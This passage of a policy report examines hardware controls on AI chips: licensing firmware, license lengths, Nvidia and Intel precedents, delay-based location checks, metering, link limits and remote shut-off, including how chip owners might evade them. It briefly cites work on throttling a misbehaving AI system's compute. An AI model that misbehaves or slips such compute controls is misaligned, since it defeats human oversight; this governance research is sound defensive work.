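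Microcode in the strict sense is poorly suited to this purpose, because an owner who disliked a licensing patch could choose not to load it. The condition would have to be in the permanent copy of the microcode, so it could apply only to new processors.

The designer could also build the check into fixed circuitry. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes putting the same loop into thousands of small circuits spread across the chip, each of which blocks a piece of essential logic until it receives a license. A firmware release could neither remove such a check nor add it to an existing chip.

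### With and without a network

In offline licensing, the chip checks the license itself and needs no connection while it works. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a model of how the public could share in governing AI agents, requires this. An authority signs licenses in a slow online process, and a fast process on the chip enforces them. Nothing that happens while an AI model is running may depend on reaching the authority.

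The license still has to reach the chip, but it doesn't have to come over a network. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes delivering it either digitally or on physical media. Under Petrie's proposal, the owner of an isolated data center could send a list of chip IDs by email or through a web page and receive a batch of licenses. Nvidia's software licensing is a commercial precedent. A customer can run a license server with no connection to Nvidia, download licenses from a web portal and load them onto the server by hand.

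Requiring attestation makes this more work. With Petrie's basic license, once the regulator has the list of IDs, files only have to travel one way, into the data center. If each renewal also requires a fresh report, the verifier's random number must go in, the report must come out, and then the license must go in. Each license could perhaps carry the random number for the next report, which would leave one trip out and one trip in per renewal.

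Petrie also describes a variant for chips that have no secure memory for recording used licenses. At each start, the chip generates a request containing random data. The owner sends the request to the regulator, which signs and returns it, and the chip then works for a set number of operations before it needs a new license. A copied license is useless because the next request contains different random data. Petrie's later design with fixed circuits uses the same method, with 128-bit random numbers and an allowance that starts from zero at every power-on. Attestation also relies on signed random data, but the verifier generates the data and the chip signs it.

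The online variant makes stockpiling much harder, since nobody can sign an answer to a request that the chip has not yet made. For the same reason, an approved owner can't store signed answers in case the network fails, and every restart requires a new exchange. Petrie considered the online variant more complex and presented it as the fallback for chips whose memory could not support the simpler variant.

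### How long a license lasts

Petrie gives the size of his example license in cycles. To convert it to time, suppose that the chip runs at 1.755 GHz, or 1.755 billion cycles per second:

10^15 ÷ (1.755 × 10^9) ≈ 570,000 seconds ≈ 6.6 days

If a regulator stopped issuing these licenses, a busy chip would therefore stop within 6.6 days, assuming its owner had no licenses in reserve. An idle chip would take longer if its clock slowed down, and a chip in a warehouse would keep its unused licenses indefinitely.

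An expiry date would close that gap, but the chip would then need a clock that its owner could not set back. *Resourced Authority* uses licenses with both a budget and a time window, which assumes such a clock. Petrie and Aarne list accurate timekeeping among the requirements for their more ambitious system. Petrie's firmware counts cycles instead, so it does not need accurate timekeeping.

How short a license can be depends partly on the chip's permanent memory. The safest place to record used licenses is in fuses, like those that hold the rollback counter. Petrie guessed that a chip might have tens or hundreds of fuse bits to spare, though he could not find out how many the H100 has. In a simple counter, each license uses up one bit. If a chip has 100 spare bits and must work for five years, each license has to last

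(5 × 365) ÷ 100 ≈ 18 days

or about 2.8 × 10^15 cycles. With the 6.6-day licenses of Petrie's example, the bits would run out after 660 days, and the chip could accept no more licenses of this kind.

Restarts use up the bits faster, because each one discards the rest of a license. If the owner restarted the chip every ten days, each 18-day license would last only ten days, and the 100 bits would run out in less than three years. A regulator would have to issue longer licenses, or the designer would have to put more memory on new chips. In his 2025 paper, Petrie allows about 2,000 bits for daily licenses over five years.

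The next table applies the same arithmetic to other license lengths. It assumes that the chips run continuously at 1.755 GHz and never restart.

| Length of license | Cycles allowed | Fuse bits used in five years | Licenses per year for 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.5 × 10^14 | 1,825 | 36.5 million |
| 6.6 days | 1.0 × 10^15 | 277 | 5.5 million |
| 18.25 days | 2.8 × 10^15 | 100 | 2.0 million |
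| 30 days | 4.5 × 10^15 | 61 | 1.2 million |
| 182.5 days | 2.8 × 10^16 | 10 | 200,000 |

Short licenses let the authority cut off a chip quickly, but they use more memory and need more renewals, each of which can go wrong. Software could handle millions of renewals a year for connected data centers, but someone might have to carry files into an isolated one every day. Long licenses are more convenient, but a chip stolen just after renewal might work for months. Stored licenses add to the delay. An owner who has just started one 18-day license and has two more in storage can keep the chip running for about 55 days. Petrie's 2025 paper recommends that licenses last for days at least, so that owners have time to restore a broken connection. O'Gara and colleagues leave the right length open.

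The shortest possible license covers a single job. In *WADJET*, El-Hadedy (2026) built a gate that enforces such a license on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits a user can configure after manufacture. The ordinary processor can start the part of the chip that runs a small language model only through this gate. A separate circuit board approves each job by encrypting its full list of instructions together with a number. Before starting the job, the gate checks the whole list, confirms that the number is higher than any it has accepted, and marks the approval as used.

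In El-Hadedy's tests, the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs and none of the 14,700 that had been altered or repeated. It added about ten microseconds to the start of each job. One pass of the language model takes 210 jobs, so the gate adds around two milliseconds per pass.

The prototype shows that a hardware gate can check approvals very often without much delay, but it got its approvals from a board set up for the purpose. A regulator in another country could not answer hundreds of requests for every pass of a model. El-Hadedy also excludes physical attacks and assumes that someone trustworthy controls the gate's key, reset and configuration. An owner who had bought a diverted chip would physically possess everything the design depends on.

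### What an unlicensed chip can still do

The most severe option is to stop the chip from starting. Secure boot already does this to a chip whose firmware has a bad signature. But a chip that has not started cannot produce a report or read a license, so a gate has to leave enough of the chip running to complete the exchange. Petrie's firmware therefore finishes secure boot first and blocks only computation.

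RAND's version would also leave a GPU partly working after its license expired, at 1 percent of its computing performance, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty proposed mechanisms. At that rate, 10,000 diverted chips could do at most the work of 100 licensed ones. While waiting for a renewal, the owner could still check that the hardware worked and perhaps run small tests. RAND compared the scheme to Intel On Demand, through which customers paid to unlock functions in processors they already owned. Intel appears to be ending that program, according to *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* (Tom's Hardware).

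Slowing a GPU by a chosen amount is hard because different work depends on different parts of the chip. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, measured this in a simulation of Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100. Their aim was to restrain a misbehaving AI system without switching off the whole chip, but a missing license could trigger the same slowdown. They simulated the two phases of a language model's work: reading the prompt, when the chip processes many words at once, and writing the answer, when it produces one piece at a time.

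| Change to the simulated GPU | Speed lost while reading the prompt | Speed lost while writing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cache (fast memory on the chip) cut to one-eighth, by reducing its associativity | 80% | Negligible |
| Delay in reaching the cache made eight times longer | Negligible | 80% |
| Clock of the on-chip network cut to one-eighth | 87% | Figure not given here |
| Clock of the main memory cut to one-eighth | Figure not given here | 68% |

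Cutting the cache would slow a chip processing long documents but barely affect one generating long answers. Lowering clock speeds would have a broader effect. GPUs can already adjust their clocks, so firmware might be able to lower them on existing chips, while the changes to the cache would need a small amount of new circuitry.

None of these cuts comes close to reducing performance to RAND's 1 percent. Even an 87 percent loss leaves 13 percent, so 10,000 diverted chips would still do the work of 1,300 unrestricted ones. Ma and Forzani found that some cuts reinforce each other when combined, but a fallback to 1 percent would probably require the firmware to keep the chip idle most of the time.

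A gate could instead leave each chip at full speed but withhold its fast links to other chips. Training a large model requires many chips that constantly exchange data, while a small group can run a finished model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes limiting each chip's fast communication to a fixed group of, for example, 128 chips. An unlicensed chip could be restricted to such a group or made to work alone. But Ansari notes that developers have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between continents, so slow links may become less of an obstacle.

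Milder restrictions do less damage when a license fails to arrive for an innocent reason. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests allowing a basic set of safe actions even without a license. But firmware would have to recognize those actions, while Petrie's on-off design doesn't need to distinguish between kinds of work.

### New chips and sold chips

On new chips, the designer can install the licensing firmware and raise the minimum firmware version before sale. On chips already in data centers, both steps need the owner's cooperation. Petrie suggests that governments compel the update by law where they can. Elsewhere, they could make it a condition of favorable treatment in later export applications, or the designer could make it a condition of the warranty. Owners could then use attestation to prove that they had complied.

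These incentives work best on owners who want to buy more chips legally. Someone with smuggled H100s has no export status to protect, probably has no warranty, and would gain nothing by installing the update. A retrofit would do little about chips already smuggled, though it could stop an updated chip from being useful if someone diverted it later. Owners who refused the update would face some pressure over time, since they would have to stay on old drivers and miss later fixes and features.

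If the condition applied only to new chips, the old ones would lose importance gradually. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that a chip generation stops being useful for the most advanced AI development 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next generation launches. They add one to four years for designing new hardware, which gives 3.7 to 7.9 years for a gate built into circuitry. Using firmware instead would avoid most of the design time, but the old chips would take just as long to fall behind. The estimate assumes that the total stock of computing power keeps growing quickly. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) accepts this gradual approach, in which each new batch raises the share of chips that are harder to misuse.

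Petrie estimated in 2024 that developers could build a proof of concept of his firmware in three months and a more robust version in six. He called this a rough guess because the relevant details of the chips are secret. He expected the work to be simpler than building Nvidia's 2021 limits on cryptocurrency mining, which had to detect a particular kind of computation.

No one appears to have publicly reported building the firmware since. In 2025 Petrie and Aarne still described it as something that might be possible, and Ansari's survey of April 2026 cites an assessment that on-chip mechanisms had no functional prototypes. El-Hadedy's later FPGA gate is a related mechanism that works, but it is not firmware for a commercial GPU. The lack of a prototype is weak evidence that the firmware is hard to build, because outside researchers cannot run their own firmware on an H100 without Nvidia's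 signature. Only Nvidia could properly test the three-month estimate on its own chips.

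## Products that already withhold functions until a vendor's check succeeds

Petrie's firmware may never have been built, but Nvidia and Intel have both sold chips that withhold some function until a check succeeds, either to earn license fees or to steer scarce chips toward preferred customers. The main precedents for the proposal are Nvidia's licensing of virtual GPUs, Intel's sale of dormant processor features, and Nvidia's 2021 limit on cryptocurrency mining. The ready state in confidential computing is a weaker precedent because the customer, rather than the vendor, gives the approval.

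### Virtual GPU licensing

Nvidia's vGPU software lets several virtual machines share one physical GPU, each running as though it had its own. Companies use it for remote office desktops, design software and dividing up AI chips. It requires a paid license, which Nvidia enforces through a renewal loop much like the one in the licensing proposals, but without attestation.

When a virtual machine starts, an Nvidia service inside it requests a license from a license server, which Nvidia hosts in the cloud or the customer runs on its own premises. The server lends the virtual machine one license from the pool the customer has bought. By default, the virtual machine keeps the license until shutdown and then returns it.

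A virtual GPU without a license still starts at full capability. For the version meant for AI and other computation, Nvidia's *Licensing* describes a 20-minute grace period, after which compute performance drops to "an idle level". Nvidia gives no percentage, but this sounds at least as severe as the 1 percent in RAND's proposal. Full performance returns as soon as the virtual machine gets a license. If a licensed machine loses contact with the license server, it keeps full capability for seven days by default, or for another period if the customer runs the server.

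The graphics versions lose performance in two steps. In release 20 of the software, according to Nvidia, these come after 20 minutes and after 24 hours. The release 16 edition of Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* and Nvidia's *About GRID Licensing Reference* list the same final restrictions, a limit of three frames per second and no CUDA.

| Situation | Graphics versions | Compute version |
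|---|---|---|
| First 20 minutes after start-up, no license | Full capability | Full capability |
| After 20 minutes, no license | 15 frames per second; CUDA programs slow down | Idle-level performance |
| After 24 hours, no license | 3 frames per second; CUDA stops; some applications fail | Idle-level performance |
| License obtained, then contact with the server lost | Full capability for up to 1 day | Full capability for 7 days by default |

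A remote desktop is nearly unusable at three frames per second, but an administrator could still log in and fix the problem. Nvidia's virtual GPU computes without a license at first and slows down later, whereas Petrie's chip would not compute until it had one. Nvidia's approach suits a seller who assumes that most missing licenses are accidents.

The lease settings show how Nvidia handles the choice between quick cut-off and tolerance of network failures. If a lease lasts a time *L* and the virtual machine tries to renew it after a fraction *r* of that time, a failed renewal leaves

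(1 − *r*) × *L*

in which to restore the connection. In the example that Nvidia gives, *L* is one day and *r* is 20 percent, so the machine tries to renew every 4.8 hours and has 19.2 hours left when an attempt fails. The same settings determine how quickly a refusal takes effect. A customer whose renewals the server began to refuse would keep working for somewhere between 19.2 and 24 hours. With a seven-day lease and the same fraction, the range would be 5.6 to 7 days, about as long as Petrie's example license lasts on a busy chip.

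Isolated sites get far longer terms. In recent versions, the file that sets up a customer's own license server is valid for three years from download. A machine with no network connection can use a license file tied to that machine until the customer's purchased entitlement expires. Nvidia could therefore stop renewing a cloud-connected customer's licenses and see the effect within days, but it might have to wait years in an isolated data center.

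### What the license server knows about the chip

The license server identifies a virtual machine, not the GPU. According to Nvidia, it does this by default with the first valid MAC address it finds, the number that labels a network connection, though an administrator can choose which of the machine's addresses it uses. In Nvidia's sample status report for a licensed share of an H100, the serial number is "N/A" and the VBIOS version is a row of zeros. The check shows that somebody has paid for a license and that a virtual machine is borrowing it, but it provides no evidence of which chip is doing the work or what firmware that chip runs.

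The server refuses a license if its clock and the client's differ by more than ten minutes, which gives some protection against owners who set a computer's clock back to extend a lease. Nvidia's *NLS client fails to acquire a license* attributes many such refusals to computers that failed to adjust when daylight saving time began or ended. Petrie's cycle-counting license avoids this problem because it contains no date.

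Customers also depend on Nvidia to keep the licensing system compatible with its other software. Nvidia set July 31, 2023 as the end of life for its older license server and told customers to move to the new system. More recently, as Nvidia's *Licensing Issues* explains, virtual machines with driver release 18.0 or later could not get a license from a customer's server until the customer upgraded the server. Nvidia can tighten its licensing rules this way because customers who want new drivers have to accept the new rules.

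Nvidia enforces some licenses only by contract. When a customer assigns a whole GPU to a virtual machine, software enforces the license for professional 3D graphics, but only the contract enforces it for ordinary office applications. In the office case, Nvidia's status command shows the product as licensed even though no server has issued a license. An H100 owner who doesn't need to divide the chip can run CUDA on all of it with the ordinary driver and no vGPU license.

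Virtual GPU licensing is good evidence that Nvidia can run a renewable license system for paying customers, with offline options and a graded loss of performance. It is of little use for judging how well such a system would resist attack, because the customer controls the virtual machine, the network and often the license server. Also, most customers are companies that want support and updates, and Nvidia could sue them for breach of contract.

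### Intel On Demand

Intel built its check into the processor. It sold selected fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors with certain features switched off, and customers could pay to switch them on. Intel first called the program Software Defined Silicon and later Intel On Demand. Customers could buy a one-time activation, either during manufacturing or after purchase, or pay according to use.

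Most of the features were accelerators, circuits built for one kind of job. *Intel On Demand*, a page by the German server maker Thomas-Krenn, lists QuickAssist, which speeds up encryption and compression, and accelerators for moving data, balancing network loads and analyzing databases. It also lists Software Guard Extensions, which isolates a program's memory from the rest of the computer. The ordinary processor cores worked without activation, so a customer who paid nothing extra still had a complete server.

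The activation works through two files. The Intel engineer David Box, in *platform/x86*, the note that introduced the Linux driver for the program, describes the steps:

1. The customer's software writes a key certificate into permanent memory inside the processor.
2. It then supplies an activation payload, a token for a particular feature. The processor authenticates the token with the key certificate and changes its own configuration to turn the feature on.
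3. Software can read back a "state certificate", which contains the processor's current configuration.

The driver only forwards these files. According to the Linux kernel's *sysfs driver intel sdsi*, the entry through which software supplies the key certificate is write-only. The processor's hardware decides whether the files are authentic, so replacing the driver would not unlock anything. A gate on AI chips would also need to make this check in hardware.

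On Demand is a license check carried out in hardware. Its state certificate is a little like attestation, since the processor produces a report on itself, but the report covers which features are on, and Box does not describe activation as depending on its contents. A one-time activation needs no renewal, so Intel cannot cut off the features by refusing to renew if the server later ends up with someone else.

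The metered version came closer to the proposed control. Phoronix's *Intel On Demand Driver Ready To Activate Your Licensed CPU Features* reported that version 6.2 of Linux added support for reading "meter certificates", in preparation for charging by use. According to Ansari, on-chip metering for AI governance still needs research and development. Intel's experience suggests that counting use on a chip is easier than making the count trustworthy when the owner wants it to be wrong.

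Uptake seems to have been poor, although Intel has published no figures. TechRadar's *Widely panned is an understatement* attributes the program's end to customers, especially cloud companies, who refused to pay for circuits already in processors they had bought. Intel had met a similar reaction to an earlier pay-to-unlock scheme, the Intel Upgrade Service for the Pentium G6950 desktop processor, which HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* describes.

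Intel appears to have ended On Demand, though it has not formally announced this. The company archived the program's public code repository on November 10, 2025, according to TechSpot's *Intel has abandoned controversial demand processor technology*, and removed many of its web pages about the program. HotHardware notes that the newer Xeon 6 processors lack the feature. Tom's Hardware adds that software support and public talks have also disappeared, and concludes that Intel has given up on the whole initiative.

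The commercial failure of Intel's On Demand reveals little about its security. Breaking it would have unlocked only an accelerator that many customers did not think worth paying for, so there was not much reason to try. The failure is still relevant to AI chips. Intel's customers objected to a lock that withheld only extras and left their processors working normally. Buyers of AI chips would have more reason to object to a lock that covered the main function and that someone else could reactivate after the sale.

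### The 2021 limit on cryptocurrency mining

Miners were the only buyers in these three cases who had a strong financial reason to defeat the check. In early 2021 Nvidia's gaming cards were scarce, partly because people were buying them to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that then paid GPU owners to repeat a particular computation. Nvidia wanted the cards to go to gamers and had a separate product line for miners. When it launched the GeForce RTX 3060 that February, it included a limit that roughly halved the card's Ethereum mining rate without slowing games.

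The limit applied when the card's work showed signs of Ethereum mining. Nvidia said that the driver, the card's firmware and the chip checked one another through a secure handshake, so that an owner could not remove the limit by changing only one of them. The check used no license server or outside verifier and did not depend on who owned the card. In May, Nvidia extended the limit to newly made versions of several faster cards.

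By then Nvidia had already removed the limit once by accident. In March, it released a test version of its driver for developers containing code meant only for internal use, which disabled the limit on the RTX 3060 in some configurations. Nvidia withdrew the driver but could not recall copies people had already downloaded. Because the driver was a genuine Nvidia release, a check for Nvidia's signature could not block it. Nvidia required a newer driver with an updated limit for RTX 3060 cards shipped from mid-May, but this did not affect cards it had already sold.

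Makers of mining software recovered the lost speed in stages, and by May 2022 they had restored the full rate on most of the limited cards. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, which removed the reason for the limit.

So the limit kept some of its effect for about 15 months. That is respectable for a measure meant to ease a temporary shortage, but a control on AI chips would have to last for most of a chip's useful life. Petrie's gate would not have to recognize mining or any other workload, but it would be just as exposed to a mistaken release. If Nvidia even once signed firmware without the license check, owners could keep it and use it on every chip whose minimum version still allowed it.

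### The three products compared

| | Virtual GPU licensing | Intel On Demand | 2021 mining limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the check looks for | A current license for the virtual machine | An authentic activation file | Signs of Ethereum mining, and a driver, firmware and chip that belong together |
| Where it runs | License server and software in the virtual machine | Processor hardware | Driver, firmware and chip |
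| What it withholds | Most compute performance, or frame rate and CUDA | Selected accelerators and a security feature | About half the mining rate |
| How quickly | 20 minutes after start-up; up to 7 days after losing the server | From delivery until activation | When it detects mining |
| Attestation or license check | License check | License check, with a readable report on the processor's settings | Neither; a check inside the machine |
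| Buyer | Willing customer | Willing customer, though often unwilling to pay | Miners were adversaries; gamers were unaffected |
| Network needed | Yes, unless the customer uses a license file | Not after a one-time activation | No |
| How it held | Still in use; little evidence about determined attackers | Intel appears to have dropped it for lack of demand | Nvidia undid it by accident within weeks; miners had the full rate back on most cards in about 15 months |

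Together, these products contain nearly every part of the proposed gate. Nvidia has run renewable licenses on data-center GPUs for years, and Intel built a processor that authenticates its own activation files without relying on the driver. The mining limit shipped to ordinary buyers in a normal product launch. A designer that wanted to ship a gate, or was ordered to by a government, would be adapting technology the industry already knows how to make.

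None of the three products requires attestation, in which a chip proves its identity and firmware to an outside verifier, before turning on a function. Nvidia runs both an attestation service and a licensing service, but its virtual GPU licenses depend on a network address. Connecting the two services seems to require only ordinary engineering, at least for customers who want the result to work.

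These products are much less informative about customers who try to defeat the check than about those who accept it. Ansari divides adversaries into commercial actors, well-resourced groups outside government, and nation-states. The miners and their software suppliers were commercial actors, and they had less to gain than the owners of diverted chips would. The mining limit cut a card's useful performance by about half, so defeating it roughly doubled what the card could earn. RAND's fallback would cut performance to 1 percent, so defeating it would make each diverted chip a hundred times more useful. An owner with thousands of such chips could justify spending far more on an attack than anyone spent on a gaming card, and no product has yet had to withstand an attack with that much funding.

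## Which controls on AI chips depend on the designer's code

The licensing loop is one of several controls researchers have proposed for AI chips. Others would report where a chip is, how much it has computed or what it has worked on, or would limit how many chips can work together. Nearly all these controls need signed code from the designer, but only some need that code to withhold a function. A chip that only reports information is probably easier to sell than one that can be disabled.

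### Location checks by signal delay

In a delay-based location check, a server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number over the internet. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. The signature shows which chip answered, and the delay limits how far away that chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. If the reply arrives after a time *T* and the signal travels at speed *v*, the chip is at most

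*D* = *v* × *T* ÷ 2

from the landmark, since the signal has to go out and come back. Light covers 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km in the glass of a fiber-optic cable. A reply after 20 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 3,000 km at the vacuum speed, or about 2,000 km if the signal went through fiber. The time the chip spends on signing also counts toward *T*, which makes the bound looser but never wrong.

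An owner can delay a reply, but that only widens the circle in which the chip could be. A regulator can set a time limit and treat any slower reply as no proof of location. GPS is much weaker evidence, because an attacker can fake its signals with about $200 of equipment. That figure comes from *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 design for delay-based checks by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.

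IAPS illustrates the method with real internet delays to a landmark in Osaka. A signal from a Tokyo data center takes 4.665 milliseconds one way, so if it traveled through fiber, the chip is within 933 km of Osaka. That rules out China, leaving aside a remote corner of North Korea's internet. A signal from Shanghai takes 24.24 milliseconds. The resulting bound of 4,848 km shows very little about where the chip is, so the regulator would investigate.

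The result depends on the assumed signal speed. At the vacuum speed, the Tokyo reply only places the chip within 1,400 km of Osaka, and Shanghai is about 1,360 km away. To exploit this, an owner in Shanghai would need a nearly straight radio or laser link to Osaka with almost no processing delay. Renting dark fiber (cable that carries no other traffic) would be far easier, but its signals would still be limited to the speed of light in fiber. Regulators could assume the vacuum speed to be safe, but IAPS expects that honest owners would then often be unable to prove where their chips are, perhaps in more than half of cases. A landmark in Tokyo would avoid the problem.

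With several landmarks, the chip has to be where all the circles overlap. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, used 168 public measurement points to place a rented B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, within 44 km of its claimed data center. They placed an older V100, whose nearest landmark was farther away, within 270 km. Either result is precise enough to tell Malaysia from China, but 270 km is not precise enough to tell Gdansk in Poland from Kaliningrad in Russia, which is about 100 km away.

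The check requires the chip to have signed firmware that answers the challenge and a key that the owner cannot copy. With a copied key, a device in Tokyo could answer in place of a chip in Shanghai. The chip doesn't need a clock, because the landmark times the response. An implementation outline with no named author, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, points out that a GPU generally can't run the internet exchange itself, so the host's CPU has to pass the messages on and the owner has to let them through the firewall.

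IAPS estimated that the scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. It assumed several dozen landmarks at most, each costing up to $3,000 to install and $6,500 a year to run. At those maximum costs, 36 landmarks would cost $810,000 over three years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) uses the same range and adds less than $1 million for the firmware. Even the highest figure is small compared with Nvidia's revenue.

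Transformer reports that the method worked on H100s in a demonstration that used ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks, so a full system might not need its own network. Avellar and Grunewald call this prototype rudimentary. Nvidia has since developed an optional version for its customers that measures delays to Nvidia's servers, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. The remaining doubts are mostly about hostile owners and the time before installation. Avellar and Grunewald note that a chip in a crate or a warehouse can't respond, so the check can detect diversion on the way to the data center only when the chip fails to appear.

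### Metering

A regulator could use a meter to see how much computation a chip has done. Some rules already depend on such totals. For example, the EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but the developers report the figure themselves. In the version that O'Gara and colleagues describe, the chip would count clock cycles or measure its activity in some other way, then sign the result with its secret key.

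The H100 already tracks operations, memory accesses, power use and link traffic, according to Ansari. But Nvidia built these counters for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a meter when the owner is hostile. Confidential mode also turns them off, so a regulator's meter would have to work separately. The small licensing circuits that Petrie proposed could keep their own counts. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use at most 0.5 percent of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such on-chip mechanisms, and another four years for enough of the new chips to reach data centers.

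A reliable counter on each chip would still not give a reliable total, because large models train on thousands of chips at once. Suppose that 10,000 chips each do 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Together they reach the EU threshold in

10^25 ÷ (10^4 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 29 days

If the owner sends in readings from only 4,000 of the chips, the total comes to 4 × 10^24, well below the threshold, even though every reading is genuine. The regulator would also have to know which chips took part.

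Metering for reports needs a protected key, a trustworthy counter and signed firmware, but no gate. A quota does need a gate, because something has to stop when the count reaches the limit, as in Petrie's license. An owner might try to avoid either control by going back to firmware without the meter. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judges that the H100's rollback protection is probably not secure enough, so new chips might be necessary. An owner who has to send reports can't easily hide old firmware, because the attestation report shows which version is running. With a quota, the owner doesn't have to send a report, so going back to the old firmware removes the limit.

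### Limits on linked chips

Limits on fast links between chips can be more than a penalty for lacking a license. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes them for exported chips in general, so that buyers couldn't combine the chips to train the most advanced models.

In a "fixed set", one of two designs that O'Gara and colleagues describe, the manufacturer assembles the chips into a pod. Each chip exchanges data at full speed with the others in its pod but has only a slow connection to anything outside. The design needs signed firmware and protected keys that let the chips recognize one another. It doesn't need a gate that depends on outside approval, because the limit is permanent. Repairs complicate the design, because someone would need the authority to admit replacement chips. Avellar and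 Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 data-center GPUs in which about 0.45 percent a year needed physical replacement. At that rate, a pod of 128 chips would need a new one about every 21 months.

The other design is an adjustable cap on how many other chips each chip will work with. Chips check one another's identity before exchanging data. A regulator could raise the cap for an approved owner by sending a signed message. Lowering it again is harder, because the owner can decline to deliver the message to the chip. A raised cap would therefore have to expire unless the regulator renewed it, which amounts to a gate on the chip's links.

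Either limit works better in the designer's firmware than in cluster-management software, because the owner controls that software. The software has information about the whole cluster, while a single chip may have little beyond its immediate neighbors, but the chip can enforce a rule more reliably. O'Gara and colleagues suggested encrypting everything a chip sends to other chips and giving the keys only to permitted partners. They noted that the H100 would probably need more hardware to do this on its direct links to other GPUs. Blackwell GPUs already encrypt that traffic, so part of the necessary hardware is on the market.

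Owners might get around a limit by sending data through the host computer, though this would be slower. They could also split a training run between pods that work on different data and exchange averaged results only occasionally. A few tampered chips could carry those averages between pods. An owner trying to escape a licensing scheme, by contrast, would have to defeat the lock on every chip.

### Proof of what a chip has worked on

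The least demanding workload check looks for outward signs of AI training. Ansari cites software that recognized training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, using data on power, network traffic and chip activity. A cloud company can collect much of this data without the chip designer's help. But nobody has systematically tested such software against owners who try to disguise their work, for example by adding irrelevant computation or dividing a job among several data centers.

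More detailed proofs would cover the model or its training data. A developer could save snapshots of the model during training so that an auditor could later check parts of the run. Confidential computing could let the developer prove that it had left out a particular dataset without showing the auditor the data it did use. Such a proof requires protected keys and signed firmware in both the CPU and the GPU, and the owner has to run software that the CPU can measure, but it doesn't require a gate. A proof about one job is no evidence about jobs on chips the owner has not declared.

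*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes to close that gap without relying on the chip designer. Optical splitters would copy the traffic on a cluster's network cables for a separate facility to check, and a gateway device would remove signals hidden in the timing or headers of messages. This is meant to stop an owner from secretly sending the results of an undeclared job out over those cables. The design does not need a processor that both sides trust, but the owner would have to let someone install the equipment.

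### Remote shut-off

The simplest remote shut-off is a signed command that the firmware carries out, but an owner can defeat it by keeping the chip offline. A dependable shut-off therefore needs a gate that restricts the chip unless its authorization is renewed, as in Petrie's licensing scheme.

In a region lock, the approval depends on a successful location check. IAPS suggests that a chip that hasn't passed the check could stop completely or lose only some of its link speed until the owner explains why. If the chip enforces the lock itself, it must measure the time since it last passed, using a trustworthy clock or a substitute such as Petrie's cycle counter. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), Nvidia would need only a firmware update for location checks, but a secure region lock might need more extensive changes.

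In *The Chip Security Act*, the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the proposed US law of that name, stresses that a location check cannot disable a chip or slow it down. That is true of the basic check, but it also means that a smuggled chip would keep working after failing it.

### What silence should cost

All the reporting controls share this weakness, and the main argument for adding a gate starts from it:

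1. A reporting control works only if the chip answers.
2. An unwilling owner can keep the chip from answering.
3. Silence must therefore cost the owner something.
4. A gate is one way to impose that cost, because a chip that doesn't answer stops working.

The main alternative is to leave the chip running and send an inspector when it goes silent.

A reporting control can work even when a chip doesn't respond, if a register lists the chips that should. IAPS counts a chip that stops reporting as suspicious. CNAS describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia and bought 2,400 AI chips. Suppose those chips were part of a registered fleet of 100,000. At the replacement rate of 0.45 percent a year, about nine chips in the fleet would need replacing in a typical week, so 2,400 stopping at once would be easy to notice. The signal would be weaker if many honest owners' chips weren't reporting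 either. Some owners keep their data centers off the internet for security, and others have chips in storage. The CAIS Action Fund notes that on-site audits could cover isolated sites.

It is harder to dispute that an owner can stop a chip from responding. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that whoever physically controls the machine can cut its power, refuse to run their test or avoid the services the test needs. Training requires fast links inside the data center, but not a connection to a landmark.

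An inspector can get around this by bringing the challenge in person. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men set up non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for servers already shipped to China. A replica cannot sign a fresh random number with the missing chip's key. Attestation would make inspectors much harder to fool, and this use does not require a gate on the chip's functions.

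Whether inspections are enough to deter an owner from ignoring location checks depends mainly on who the owner is. An established company could face fines and lose access to future exports. A shell company has much less to lose, and Grunewald told Transformer that such companies disappear after reselling the chips. In the Malaysian case, the smuggler installed the chips in a local data center to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China. A location check would have shown officials that the chips had stopped responding after the visit. They could have looked for the seller and watched that route more closely, but the buyer in China would still have had 2,400 working chips.

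Inspections also take staff. Avellar and Grunewald say the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the export controls, has a small budget and outdated technology. They recommend using delay checks first, with video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong. They also suggest selecting chips at random and giving their owners 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby US embassy or trade office. This would require no code from the designer, but again it would deter only owners who care about the consequences of failing to produce a chip.

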